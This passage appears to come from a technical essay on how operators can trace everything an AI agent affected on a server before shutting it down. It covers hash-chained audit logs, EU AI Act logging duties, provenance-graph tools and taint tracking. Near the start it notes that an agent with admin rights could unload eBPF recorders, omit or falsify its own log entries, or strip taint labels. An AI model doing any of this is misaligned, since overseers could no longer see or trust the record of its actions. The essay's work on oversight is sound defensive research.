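The recorder also needs protection. Zheng and colleagues call AgentSight's recording points tamper-proof, but an administrator, or an agent with administrator rights, can unload eBPF programs. A program can more easily avoid the probes on the encryption library by using its own encryption code. The kernel would still record that program's connections, but AgentSight would not capture the unencrypted text.

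### What a hash chain proves

To make later changes visible, many logs put a hash of each record into the next one. In Sharif's format, record number $N$ contains

$$h_N = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(r_{N-1})),$$

where $r_{N-1}$ is the whole previous record, including its own hash. JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone alters record 5, its hash no longer matches the one in record 6, and anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

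But a person who controls the whole log can alter record 5 and then recompute every later hash. Sharif's draft addresses this with optional digital signatures and a hash of the complete session, which the company should deposit in a separate append-only store. Nobody can rewrite the session unnoticed after that deposit, but until then someone can cut off the last few records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Under the draft, monitors should therefore look for sessions that lack a closing record.

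None of this shows that the log was complete or true. Suppose P0 keeps its own log and creates K without recording it. Every hash will still match, because the chain connects only the records that exist. P0 could also write that it had deleted V while V was still on, and the chain would preserve the false entry. The draft acknowledges that an agent could omit or alter records of its own actions. For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, it recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through. The gateway would record the creation of K if the request went through it, but it would miss P2, which started on the server without sending anything.

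Comparing independent logs is a better way to find omissions. If the cloud provider recorded K's creation at 10:09 and the company didn't, the operator knows that an event is missing from the company's log and roughly when it happened. But few agent systems seem to offer even the weaker protection of a hash chain. Wang and colleagues reviewed work on agent traces and found few reports of traces designed to reveal tampering.

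Sharif's draft is also right about when to write the record. For systems that the EU treats as high-risk, it requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent and expects a second one afterwards, so a crash partway through the action would still leave the first record.

Its privacy rules are less helpful for a shutdown. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail and stores only a hash of a tool call's parameters. The entry for V would give the tool's name and the time, but not which machine P0 ordered. An investigator can use the hash to confirm an exact guess, but can't recover the parameters from it. The draft does allow a separate, access-controlled store for the raw data, linked by record number, and an operator who wants to be able to do a shutdown should keep one. The draft is one person's work in progress, so no one has to follow it, and it expires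 in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

### What EU law requires

The main legal duty to keep such logs is in *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. The article sets a minimum content only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it does not require logs of specific events such as process starts or tool calls.

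These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft, from 19 August 2026, still gives the old date of August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

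Once the duties apply, providers will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to do the same, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so the company in the example would not have to obtain B's logs. An agent that moves a database of reports would probably not count as high-risk anyway, because the category depends mainly on the system's purpose.

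*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs don't capture. The duties are still a year away, so no regulator has tested that reading. But the missing information would still help with T. The kernel can show that P0 added the task, and the tool log can show the command, but only a record of what the employee asked for or approved can show whether the company wanted the task to run every night.

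## Building the graph and tracing forward from the agent

If the company's server logged every process start, read and write, the operator at 10:20 may have a million events to search, only a handful of which connect P0 to P2. People who investigate break-ins met this problem first, though they usually worked backward from a symptom, such as an altered file, to the intruder's way in.

### Walking the graph backwards and forwards

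King and Chen (2003) presented BackTracker in *Backtracking Intrusions*. The tool logs system calls (programs' requests to the kernel) on a Linux machine and links them into a graph. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of provenance-based auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, credits BackTracker as the first demonstration that provenance could help investigate intrusions. BackTracker reads the log backwards and gives each item it adds to the graph a time limit. Suppose an administrator knows that a file had the wrong contents by time 10. If process C wrote to the file at time 6, C joins the graph with a limit of 6. A file that C read at time 5 also joins, but one that C read at time 7 does not.

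King and Chen tried this on a computer they had deliberately left open to attack. One day's log held 155,344 objects (such as processes and files) and 1,204,166 events. Tracing back from an altered login program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to check by hand. A set of filters then cut the graph to 24 objects and 28 events.

Two years later, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues traced the same graph forwards to find an intrusion's consequences. The time rule reverses, so an event counts only if the intrusion had already reached the event's source. In one of their examples, which closely resembles T, an intruder logs in and schedules a job for that night that slowly scans the network for vulnerable machines. Neither the login nor the scan is suspicious enough to raise an alarm, but a trace through the schedule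 file connects them.

They also followed connections between machines by matching each packet's addresses and sequence number at both ends. Such a trace stops at any machine that lacks the recorder. In the running example it would stop at V and at B, so the rest of this section covers only the company's server.

### The forward algorithm

Write each event as $(u, v, t)$, meaning that $u$ could have affected $v$ at time $t$. If P0 writes to F, then $u$ is P0 and $v$ is F. If S reads F, then $u$ is F and $v$ is S. The trace runs as follows:

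1. Start with a set that contains only P0.
2. Sort the events by time.
3. Take the next event. If $u$ is already in the set and $v$ is not, add $v$, and store the event as the reason for adding it. Otherwise, skip the event.
4. Repeat step 3 until the log ends, and continue as new events arrive.

One pass is enough because the events are sorted. When the algorithm reaches an event, it has already processed every earlier event that could have added $u$ to the set. The stored reasons let the operator trace the path from P0 to any item and judge each link.

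With some invented times, the server's log gives this:

| Time | Event | Edge | Is the source in the set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | P0 starts P1 | P0 → P1 | yes | add P1 |
| 10:05 | P1 starts P2 | P1 → P2 | yes | add P2 |
| 10:06 | S writes to L | S → L | no | skip |
| 10:07 | P0 writes a setting to F | P0 → F | yes | add F |
| 10:08 | Q, a short-lived program, reads L and exits | L → Q | no | skip |
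| 10:11 | P0 adds T to the schedule | P0 → T | yes | add T |
| 10:12 | S rereads F | F → S | yes | add S |
| 10:13 | S writes to L | S → L | yes | add L |
| 10:14 to 10:20 | 40 programs read L | L → each program | yes | add all 40 |

A search that ignored time would have included Q, which read L too early to be affected.

Some events last a while, as when two processes share memory, and the log may show only that the sharing began at time $x$ and ended at time $y$. King and Chen have a backward rule for these, and the forward rule is its mirror image. Let $\tau(u)$ be the time at which $u$ joined the set. Then $v$ joins if $y \geq \tau(u)$, and it joins at

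$$\tau(v) = \max(x, \tau(u)).$$

So if $u$ was in the set before the sharing began, $v$ joins when it begins. If $u$ joined partway through, $v$ joins at that moment.

### Dependence explosion

The set now has 47 members. It includes P0 because the trace started there, and P1, P2 and T because P0 or its descendants created them. The other 43 are there because of one setting in F. At 10:20, 42 programs in the set besides P0 are running, and P0 and its descendants started only one of them, P2.

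If each of the 40 readers writes one file, and three further programs read each file, the set grows by 40 files and 120 programs, to 207. The scheduler will also join the set when it next reads its schedule, as will every job it starts after that.

This growth is dependence explosion. It happens because the kernel sees what goes into S and what comes out, but not what S does in between. To be safe, the trace has to assume that every output depends on every earlier input. For a program that handles $n$ requests in turn, with one input and one output each, that gives

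$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

links, even if only $n$ of them are real. After 1,000 requests, the graph has 500,500 links where 1,000 would do.

Real graphs are very large as a result. *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation* (Fang, Gao and colleagues) reports that they typically have more than 100,000 edges. In its main example, somebody downloads a malicious file and renames it to hide it. The trace back from the renaming has 194,208 nodes and 3,273,769 edges, and only 12 of those edges belong to the attack. In *ZEBRA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a staged data theft across two machines produced 154,353 edges, 20 of them relevant.

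Those figures describe attacks that researchers staged, and the first comes from a backward trace. Forward traces also grow large, as later examples show, but how far a trace from an agent spreads will depend on which long-running programs it touches. An agent that only writes to its own folder may leave a small graph.

Researchers have spent two decades making these graphs smaller, nearly always to help analysts explain attacks. An analyst loses little when a tool prunes a harmless branch, and even if it prunes a harmful one, the rest of the graph may still show how the intruder got in. In a shutdown, however, a pruned branch may represent a program that is still running, so the operator has to know whether a tool discards links or only ranks them.

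### Ignoring noisy files and events

The simplest remedy is to keep a list of things to leave out of the graph. Each new command shell on Linux reads .bash_history, a file of past commands, and writes to it on closing, so every shell appears to depend on all earlier ones. King and Chen filter out this file and a few like it. They acknowledge that filtering can remove a vital link, and recommend it only where it removes a lot of noise at little risk.

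They also distinguish affecting something from controlling it. Anyone who has ever created a file in a shared folder affects a program that lists the folder's files, but it is hard to make an existing program do a chosen task just by creating a file name. Somebody could write a new program that waits for the name to appear, but the log would show them writing and running it. BackTracker therefore concentrates on events that give a lot of control, such as starting a process or changing a file's contents.

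This argument applies well to agents. If P0 wrote a script that waits for a file to disappear, the trace would find the script because P0 wrote it. The argument works less well for ordinary software that already watches a folder and processes whatever arrives, because a new file name is enough to start a job.

### Splitting programs into units of work

Long-running programs typically run a loop that waits for a request and then handles it. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu examined 94 such programs (51 servers and 43 programs with a user interface) and found this kind of loop in every one. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit, so it traces an output to the inputs of its own unit instead of to everything the program has read.

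But one request can pass through several units. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and another thread takes it out and answers it. BEEP has to join those two units without joining all the others, so it analyzes training runs of the program to find memory that belongs to a single request, such as the queue entry. It ignores memory that many passes through the loop touch, such as a log buffer or a counter, because following it would connect everything again. BEEP then modifies the program to log the start of each unit and the unit's use of the chosen memory. This logging slowed the programs that were timed by less than 1.4%.

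In one forward-tracing test of BEEP, a volunteer used a computer for 24 hours. In the thirteenth hour, a colleague broke in through its file-transfer server, installed a backdoor and edited .bash_history. With the ordinary log, the trace included 348 processes and 512 files, because each shell the volunteer opened afterwards read the edited history. With BEEP's log, it included four processes and one file. Shutting down everything on the longer list would have closed the volunteer's own sessions unnecessarily. Pruning can therefore prevent many false inclusions. In backward traces from 100 randomly chosen files, BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller.

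But BEEP discards links, and it could discard a real one in S. At 10:12, one pass through S's loop reads F and stores the setting in memory, where each later backup reads it. Many units touch that piece of memory, so BEEP's rule ignores it. BEEP therefore loses the link from F to the backups, even though every backup uses the agent's setting.

*Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) identifies a similar gap for shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs use. A program usually loads its libraries before its main loop begins, so no unit appears to depend on them. If P0 had altered a library, BEEP could miss the effect on every program that loaded it. In both cases, a program reads something once and then uses it for everything, as it does with a configuration that an agent has changed.

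### Letting labels fade

In *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar treat each program as a single unit and let suspicion fade instead. Their tool, MORSE, gives each program and file an integrity score between 0 and 1, and treats anything below 0.5 as suspicious. A program that reads a file takes the lower of its own score and the file's. Two rules then raise the scores again if the program is benign, meaning that neither its code nor whoever launched it is suspicious.

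The first rule, attenuation, weakens the label each time a program passes it on. If a program with score $s$ writes to a file with score $f$, the file's new score is

$$\min(s + a,\ f),$$

where $a$ is a small fixed amount. The second rule, decay, weakens the label over time. At regular intervals, the program's score becomes

$$\max(s,\ ds + 0.75(1-d)),$$

where $d$ is between 0 and 1, so a benign program's score drifts up towards 0.75.

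This example uses $a = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, chosen for easy arithmetic. If F, which P0 wrote, scores 0, then S's score drops to 0 when it reads F at 10:12. If S writes to L immediately, L gets 0.2. A program that reads L drops to 0.2 and writes a file that gets 0.4. A program that reads that file writes another that gets 0.6, which is no longer suspicious, so the trace ends a few steps after S. Meanwhile, S's score rises from 0 to 0.375 after one interval and to 0.5625 after two, when MORSE starts treating S as harmless.

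Decay is based on the assumption that a benign program will misbehave soon after a malicious file takes it over. Attenuation is based on the difficulty of building a chain of files that each take over the next program. Both assumptions are sensible for intruders but wrong for S, because nothing has taken it over. S is using the setting as its designers intended, and will still be doing so next month.

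MORSE applies a stricter rule to programs that a suspect launched. Suspect code keeps its label in full. An ordinary program started by suspect code can drift only up to 0.45, so it never crosses the threshold. If the operator marks P0 as suspect, P2 will stay on the list however long it runs. The operator would have to mark P0 by hand, because an agent's harness is normally legitimate software.

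Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on records from two government-sponsored exercises in which professionals played the attackers. Fading labels made the graphs 35 times smaller and cut false alarms more than tenfold, without losing any significant attacker activity. In one attack, ransomware encrypted a user's files just before a routine backup copied the whole folder. A plain forward trace from the ransomware reached tens of thousands of nodes. The backup program didn't need to be stopped, though someone might have wanted to undo the copies it made.

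### Weighting edges by relevance

DepImpact, the tool that Fang and colleagues built, starts from an alert and works in four stages:

1. It traces backwards from the alert.
2. It gives each edge a weight based on its timing, the amount of data that moved and the number of connections its nodes have. It chooses the weights to separate edges that look like part of the attack from the rest, and scales them among the edges leaving each node.
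3. It works back from the alert to score each node by its likely impact on it. If $w(u,v)$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$, the score of $u$ is

$$I(u) = \sum_v w(u,v)\, I(v).$$

4. It ranks the possible starting points by score, traces forward from the top few, and keeps only the edges that appear in both the backward trace and the forward trace.

Fang and colleagues tested this on ten attacks of their own and five from a public dataset, about 150 million events in all. It reduced graphs of around a million edges to 234 on average, and kept every edge they considered critical to the attack.

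An edge is "critical" here if it helped cause the alert, which makes the last stage dangerous to use for a shutdown. Suppose the alert is an odd line that S wrote to L at 10:13. The backward trace finds S, F and P0. The forward trace from P0 finds those plus P1, P2 and T. Only P0, F, S and L appear in both, so DepImpact drops P2 and T, which had nothing to do with the odd line. The result explains the line but is the wrong list for a shutdown, because it omits the one running program that the agent's own script started and keeps a backup service that the company needs.

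Apart from a preliminary step that merges or removes redundant events, the first three stages keep everything in the backward trace from the alert. An operator could use the weights to sort a forward trace, but Fang and colleagues designed them to pick out attacks, so someone would have to check whether they work for ordinary agent activity. The operator may also have no alert to start from, if no one has noticed anything P2 did.

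### Adding what applications say about themselves

Many programs keep logs of what they are doing, but a kernel recorder treats these logs like any other file. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) adds the log messages to the graph. It first analyses each program's compiled code to find where it writes log messages and the orders in which they can occur. While the program runs, a kernel module catches each message and notes the process, thread and time. OmegaLog then uses the order of the messages to divide the program's run into units and attaches each message to its unit.

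In OmegaLog's simplest example, a web server sends two visitors different pages. The kernel's graph has one node for the server, connected to both visitors and both pages, so it doesn't show which visitor received which page. OmegaLog can separate the two requests by using the server's own log, which has one line for each. OmegaLog needs no training runs or changes to the programs, and it slowed them by 4% on average.

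This could help a lot with S. If S logs "settings reloaded" at 10:12 and "backup complete" at 10:13, the operator learns what S did with F without guessing from reads and writes. Attaching the messages to the graph only adds information, but the division into units discards links, so a setting that S loads in one unit and uses in all the others could get lost, as it does with BEEP.

OmegaLog works only if programs write useful log messages and follow their normal control flow. Hassan and colleagues assume that no attacker has altered that flow. A script that P0 wrote may log nothing, but the operator hardly needs OmegaLog for it, since everything the script does is already downstream of P0.

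### Why Windows makes tracing harder

Nearly all of this research used Linux or similar systems. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (2026), Liu, Inam and colleagues ran a three-week exercise in which a student carried out an attack that spread from machine to machine. The exercise used five Windows machines and one Linux file server, all running the same commercial monitoring product. For each machine, they traced forwards from the attack's causes and backwards from its effects, and kept the overlap. The Linux server's graph had 33 nodes. The smallest Windows graph, from a server with a roughly similar workload, had 3,173, and the largest had 24,124.

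Much of the difference comes from how Windows is built. On Linux, programs usually get operating system services from the kernel, which the graph leaves out. On Windows, many of these services run as ordinary programs, so each request appears in the graph as contact between two programs. One such service had connections to more than 1,900 processes, and a trace that reaches it will treat each of them as possibly influenced by any other. Windows programs also read many more recorded configuration entries, which clutter the graph but mostly carry nothing from one program to another. The exercise included only one Linux machine, so the hundredfold gap is a rough guide, but the direction of the difference seems clear.

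The monitoring product also adds false links on both systems, because it records that a program opened a file but not each read and write or the end of the access. The trace must therefore allow for use at any later time, so $y = \infty$ in the rule for events that last. If S opened F at 08:00 and P0 writes to F at 10:07, S joins the set at 10:07, whether or not it ever rereads F. An operator with only this kind of log can't use the time of S's last read to clear S.

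Liu and colleagues reduced the Windows graphs by 91% to 98% with four rules, and every step of the attack stayed connected. They left out 80 Windows services after checking each by hand, and for certain others, they followed only events within two seconds of each other. They merged files with similar names and paths, and removed any file or configuration entry that only one process had touched.

Applying the last rule in a shutdown would be a bad mistake. At 10:20, P0 is the only process that has touched N, so the rule would remove N from the graph even though C will load it tomorrow. The rule could also remove a configuration entry that starts a program at the next login, because the process that wrote the entry may be the only one to touch it before then. The rule works when an analyst looks back at a finished attack, because a file that no other process opened cannot have passed anything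 on.

### Keeping the links

An operator can get much of the benefit of these remedies without letting them delete anything:

| Remedy | What it discards | How to use it and keep every link |
|---|---|---|
| BackTracker's ignore lists | chosen files and types of event | hide them in the drawing but keep them in the list |
| BEEP and OmegaLog | links between units that seem unrelated | keep the link for the whole program and mark it "unconfirmed" |
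| MORSE | suspicion that has faded past the threshold | sort by score, with no threshold |
| DepImpact | everything outside the paths to an alert | use the weights only for sorting |
| The Windows rules | some services, slow responses and files that one process touched | group them, and check whether anything could still load the files |

Another approach is to let the analyst do the pruning. Yang and colleagues' system, ZEBRA, has a query language for searching the log, tracing from the matches, and then searching the trace. In 28 staged attacks, this produced graphs with about one-eighteenth as many edges as plain tracing. Whatever a query leaves out stays in the database, so the operator can run a different query later, such as one for running processes that are reachable from P0 only through a file.

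To save storage, some tools permanently delete events before anyone can trace them. Inam and colleagues tested eight methods of doing this. The most aggressive removed 87.3% of the log, and all eight together removed only 90.7%, because they tended to remove the same events. Software for spotting unusual activity tended to perform worse as the methods removed more. Ordinary lossless compression shrank the logs by a factor of 22.8, compared with 10.8 for the deletions. Combining the two gave a factor of 185. A company that wants to be able to trace its agents should try compression first and see whether the cost is acceptable.

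Ranking also has a drawback. If the operator has an hour and can check fifty items, anything ranked lower goes unchecked, so it matters which links the ranking applies to. Descent doesn't need ranking, because in the example it adds only P1, P2 and T, which the operator can check in minutes.

Ranking applies to the other 43 items, which all depend on two links, from F to S and from S to L. Checking those links is much quicker than investigating 40 programs one by one. If P0 wrote the value that F already contained, the operator can rule out the whole branch. If the value is new, the operator has to find out whether it changed anything that S wrote to L by following the data through S itself, byte by byte if necessary.

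## Following the agent's data through ordinary programs

The forward trace put L and its 40 readers on the operator's list but did not show whether any part of P0's setting ended up in L. Dynamic taint tracking can show whether any did and, if so, in which bytes of L. To do this, the operator runs S under a tool that copies taint labels one instruction at a time.

### Sources, rules and sinks

Whoever sets up a taint tracker has to choose where labels start (the sources), how they spread, and where the tool checks for them (the sinks). Here the source is the text that P0 wrote to F, and the sink is any write to L.

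Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, set out the usual rules for spreading labels. A copy gets the label of the original. A constant in the program's own code has no label. The result of a calculation has a label if any of its inputs does:

$$\lambda(a \circ b) = \lambda(a) \lor \lambda(b),$$

where $\lambda(a)$ is true if $a$ has a label and $\circ$ is any operation, such as addition.

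Suppose the setting is the largest number of backups S may keep. P0 raised it from 12 to 30, and the archive holds 12. Stripped to its essentials, S runs five lines:

| Line | Result | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. limit := read(F) | 30 | yes | F is the source |
| 2. stored := count(archive) | 12 | no | P0 never touched the archive |
| 3. free := limit − stored | 18 | yes | one input has a label |
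| 4. append stored to L | "12" in L | no | copy of an unlabelled value |
| 5. append free to L | "18" in L | yes | copy of a labelled value |

The processor carries out line 3 as three instructions. It loads the limit into a register (a small store inside the processor), subtracts the number of stored backups, and writes the result to the memory that holds "free". The tool adds its own code to each instruction, so the label passes from the limit to the register, stays there through the subtraction, and then passes to that memory.

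The labels are stored in shadow memory, a second map with an entry for each byte of the program's memory. Newsome and Song (2005), in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, use four shadow bytes per real byte. These are empty if the byte is unlabelled, and otherwise point to a record of how the data entered the program, with a copy of the data. Their tool can also chain these records together, so an investigator can follow a labelled byte back through every step to its source. Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues (2012), in *libdft*, use at most one shadow byte per real byte. It has room for eight different labels, which an operator could use to track several of the agent's files at once.

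### Sorting the forty readers

The "18" in L has a label and the "12" does not. If the kernel recorder logged which part of L each program read, the operator can compare those ranges with the position of the "18". If, for example, 28 of the 40 programs stopped reading before the "18", none of the agent's bytes reached them through L, and the operator has only 12 programs left to examine.

Those 12 programs received the agent's data but may not have used it. Programs usually read a log in large blocks and may then search it for a single word. To find out whether one of the 12 used the data, the operator can run it under the same tool and check whether the label reaches anything it writes.

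This only works if the labels on L are as fine-grained as the labels in memory. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) tracked private data through Android phones with one label for each file. Under that scheme, line 5 would label the whole of L, and all 40 readers would be back on the list. libdft lets its users run their own code whenever a program writes to a file, so they could record the labelled positions, but they would have to write that code themselves.

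### Labels that get lost in a table

To write 18 as text, a program has to turn the number into the characters "1" and "8". Some programs do this by looking up each digit in a table. The characters in the table are constants, so they have no label, and neither do the copies that end up in L. Under the rules above, all 40 readers would then look clean.

Newsome and Song describe the same problem in a Microsoft web server that translates incoming text through a table. The obvious repair is to label the result of a lookup if either the value or its address in memory has a label:

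$$\lambda(\text{result}) = \lambda(\text{address}) \lor \lambda(\text{value}).$$

The wider rule is often too broad. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, which uses the first byte of each packet to choose a printing routine from a table. An attack detector that followed the wider rule would raise an alarm almost every time tcpdump ran.

Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos criticized this wider rule, known as pointer tainting, both for labeling data it shouldn't and for missing data it should label. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replies that many of their objections apply only when analysts use the rule to study malware, not when it protects a program's memory from corruption. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the operator much, because tracing P0's setting is closer to studying malware. It means following data wherever it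 goes, whereas protecting memory means checking a few sensitive values. Enck and colleagues cite Slowinska and Bos for a particularly bad case, in which the stack pointer is labeled by mistake. This register holds the address of the program's current working data, so a false label there can spread to nearly everything.

Settings seem especially prone to this kind of spread. TaintDroid gave no false alarms in a study of 30 apps, but only after Enck and colleagues stopped labelling one source, a subscriber number that includes codes for the phone's country and network. Android uses those codes as settings when it sends other data. Because TaintDroid kept one label for each message, the label spread to everything in the message, and then to everything computed from it. Enck and colleagues suggest finer labels for such sources, and F needs them too.

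### Flow without copying

So far the agent's data has moved by copying or calculation, which is explicit flow. Information can also move through a program's choices:

$$\text{if } x = 1 \text{ then } y := 1 \text{ else } y := 0.$$

If $x$ can only be 0 or 1, $y$ always ends up equal to $x$. But both values assigned to $y$ are constants, so the rules leave $y$ unlabelled even when $x$ has a label. This is called implicit flow, and Newsome and Song chose to ignore it because outside data affects a program's branches all the time in normal use.

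A tool could instead label everything a program assigns inside a branch that depends on labelled data, but it would then have to know where the branch ends. Schwartz and colleagues give a short program that sets $y$ to 1 only if $x$ is 1, and then sets $z$ to 42 in every case. Only $y$ depends on $x$, but a single run cannot show this, because the processor carries out one assignment after the other. Somebody has to analyse the code, including the path the program did not take.

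Even a correct analysis may label far too much. Suppose F also has an on/off switch for backups, P0 rewrote that line too, and S begins with "if backups are on". The whole backup is inside that branch, so every byte that S adds to L gets a label, including the "12". The labels are defensible, since S would have written none of those bytes with the switch off, but they leave the operator with the same 40 programs as the forward trace. Kemerlis and colleagues ignore branches for this reason. They report that Dytan, an earlier tool that could follow branches, often labelled a huge amount of data.

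Ignoring branches can miss some of the agent's effects. Suppose S also has the line "if free = 0, write 'archive full' to L", and one of the 28 cleared readers, U, stops uploading files when it finds that warning. Under the old limit of 12, the archive was full and U would have stopped. P0 raised the limit, so S wrote no warning and U is still uploading. The agent changed what U does, even though none of the agent's bytes reached U. Labelling what S writes inside the branch would not have caught this, because the branch never ran and so wrote nothing to label.

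### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, a definition that covers the case of U. According to SRI, where researchers developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if "no action performed by" the first can influence what the second later sees.

A simple formal version fits the example. Let $w$ be a sequence of actions by P0 and everyone else, let $w_{-\text{P0}}$ be the same sequence with P0's actions deleted, and let $O_U$ be what U reads afterwards. P0 does not interfere with U if

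$$O_U(w) = O_U(w_{-\text{P0}}) \quad \text{for every possible } w.$$

Noninterference is defined by comparing runs, whereas an ordinary rule, such as "S must never write to F", applies to one run at a time. A tool can catch a violation of an ordinary rule when it happens. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* argues more generally that nobody can capture security properties just by outlawing certain behaviours.

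Suppose there are two versions of S, one with the "archive full" line and one without. With 18 places free, both write the same bytes to L, but only the version without the line satisfies the equation for a reader that looks at nothing but warnings. Someone who saw only what S wrote in this run could not tell which version had run. A tool that also had the code could do better, but it would have to reason about runs that did not happen, which for large programs soon means guessing.

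The operator only needs to know whether the equation holds for one $w$, the sequence that took place this morning. This is the counterfactual test again, restricted to what one program read. Two runs are enough to answer it, provided that the second repeats the first with only P0 removed.

That proviso is harder to meet than it looks. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, found the treatment of causal factors in models like this "very tricky", and concluded that programs have to count as inputs to the system too. If P0 had edited S's code as well as its setting, a second run that restored only the setting would still include P0's code edits, and the comparison would understate P0's influence.

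### Halting the program or running it twice

Some monitors prevent implicit flow instead of labelling it. Under one strict rule, the monitor halts a program that is about to change an unlabelled variable inside a branch that depends on labelled data. Suppose $x$ is labelled, $y$ is unlabelled and starts at 0, and the program sets $y$ to 1 only if $x$ is 1. If $x$ is 1, the monitor halts the program before the change; otherwise, the program finishes with $y = 0$. Every run that finishes therefore has $y = 0$, so an observer can learn about $x$ only from whether the program finished.

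The drawback is that the monitor halts a great many harmless programs. In the version of S with an on/off switch, it would halt the service at the start of the first backup, which is the kind of unnecessary stop an operator would want to avoid.

Another approach, secure multi-execution, runs the program twice. One copy gets the real data, and the other gets a default value in place of the labelled data. The readers that need protection receive only the second copy's output, so the values they receive cannot depend on P0's setting, whatever S does internally. But this roughly doubles the computation, and it changes what correct programs do. With the old limit of 12 as the default, L would report a full archive when 18 places are free, and U would stop uploading.

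As a diagnosis after the event, running S twice is much more attractive. The operator makes an isolated copy of S and runs it once with the limit at 30 and once at 12:

| Limit | Stored | Free | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (P0's value) | 12 | 18 | none |
| 12 (old value) | 12 | 0 | "archive full" |

The comparison finds both effects, including the missing warning that the labels could not show, and does not flag the "12". It also avoids the problem with digit tables, because it does not require looking inside S.

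For this comparison to work, the two runs must start from the same archive and use the same clock readings and random numbers, or L will differ for reasons unrelated to P0. The operator must also know the old value, which may be in an earlier backup of F. The copy must have no access to the real archive, since a backup service that is over its limit may start deleting data. The result applies only to the alternative value tested. If an employee would have raised the limit to 20 anyway, the right comparison is with 20, and neither run produces a warning.

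### Programs that the agent wrote

Taint tracking suits S because the company had S before P0 arrived, so P0 had no part in deciding how S moves data. It is less suited to P2. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008), in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, argue that the method works well on trusted software and badly on code whose author may want to avoid it. Such an author can remove the labels by passing data through branches as often as needed.

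The safe response is to assume that anything an untrusted program writes could contain anything it has read. As Cavallaro and colleagues point out, tracking bytes then has no advantage over treating the whole process as one unit. They had malware in mind, and we have no reason to think P0's migration script is hiding anything. But ordinary scripts are full of branches and table lookups, so labels could still get lost in P2 by accident.

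The operator loses nothing by taking the cautious view of P2, because P2 is already on the list by descent and the kernel's log shows which files it wrote. Byte-level tracking is more useful for older programs that passed the agent's data on to something else.

### What it costs

The extra work on every instruction makes taint tracking slow, though how slow depends on the tool and the program:

| Source | Test | Effect on speed |
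|---|---|---|
| Newsome and Song | compressing a 15-megabyte package with bzip2 | 37.2 times slower |
| Newsome and Song | serving a small web page | about 25 times slower |
| Kemerlis and colleagues | common command-line tools | 1.14 to 6.03 times slower |
| Kemerlis and colleagues | the Apache web server and MySQL database | 1.25 to 4.83 times slower |
| Kemerlis and colleagues | loading pages in Firefox | 7 to 8 times slower on average |
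| Enck and colleagues | a processor-heavy test on a phone | benchmark score 32% lower |

Newsome and Song's tool was an unoptimised prototype, and part of the delay came from the emulator it ran on, which made bzip2 run 3.1 times slower even without tracking. A later tool, *Sdft* (2021), tracks data 1.58 times faster on average than a 64-bit version of libdft. It replaces step-by-step tracking inside common library functions with ready-made summaries of which inputs affect which outputs.

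TaintDroid needs much less computation because it tracks variables only in apps that run on Android's interpreter, assumes the system's own libraries behave in known ways, and gives each message or file a single label. That was enough to find that 15 of the 30 apps sent users' locations to advertising servers. But the approach depends on Android's design, and S is presumably an ordinary compiled program. Like the kernel's records, TaintDroid also covers only one machine.

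Tracking least affects programs that spend their time waiting. In the libdft tests, Apache hardly slowed down when it sent large files over a slow network, because the tracking took place while the server was waiting. A backup service that mostly copies files might slow down only a little, while one that compresses everything would be nearer to the sixfold slowdown measured with bzip2.

These measurements are between five and twenty-one years old, and tracking does not necessarily slow programs by a smaller percentage on faster machines. Enck and colleagues found that TaintDroid lowered the phone's score by 18% with Android's code accelerator off and by 32% with it on, because the accelerator sped up the rest of the work more than the tracking. An operator should therefore time the tool on a copy of S before relying on any of these numbers.

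Labelling less data doesn't make libdft faster either, because the code it adds runs whether or not any data has a label. libdft slows S as much when following the two characters "30" as when following a gigabyte.

### Choosing what to track

A company would find it hard to justify running all its servers this way all the time in case an agent someday needs tracing. At a threefold slowdown, a busy machine would need two more to do the same work. AgentLoupe's coarser labels add little enough overhead that a company could leave them on permanently.

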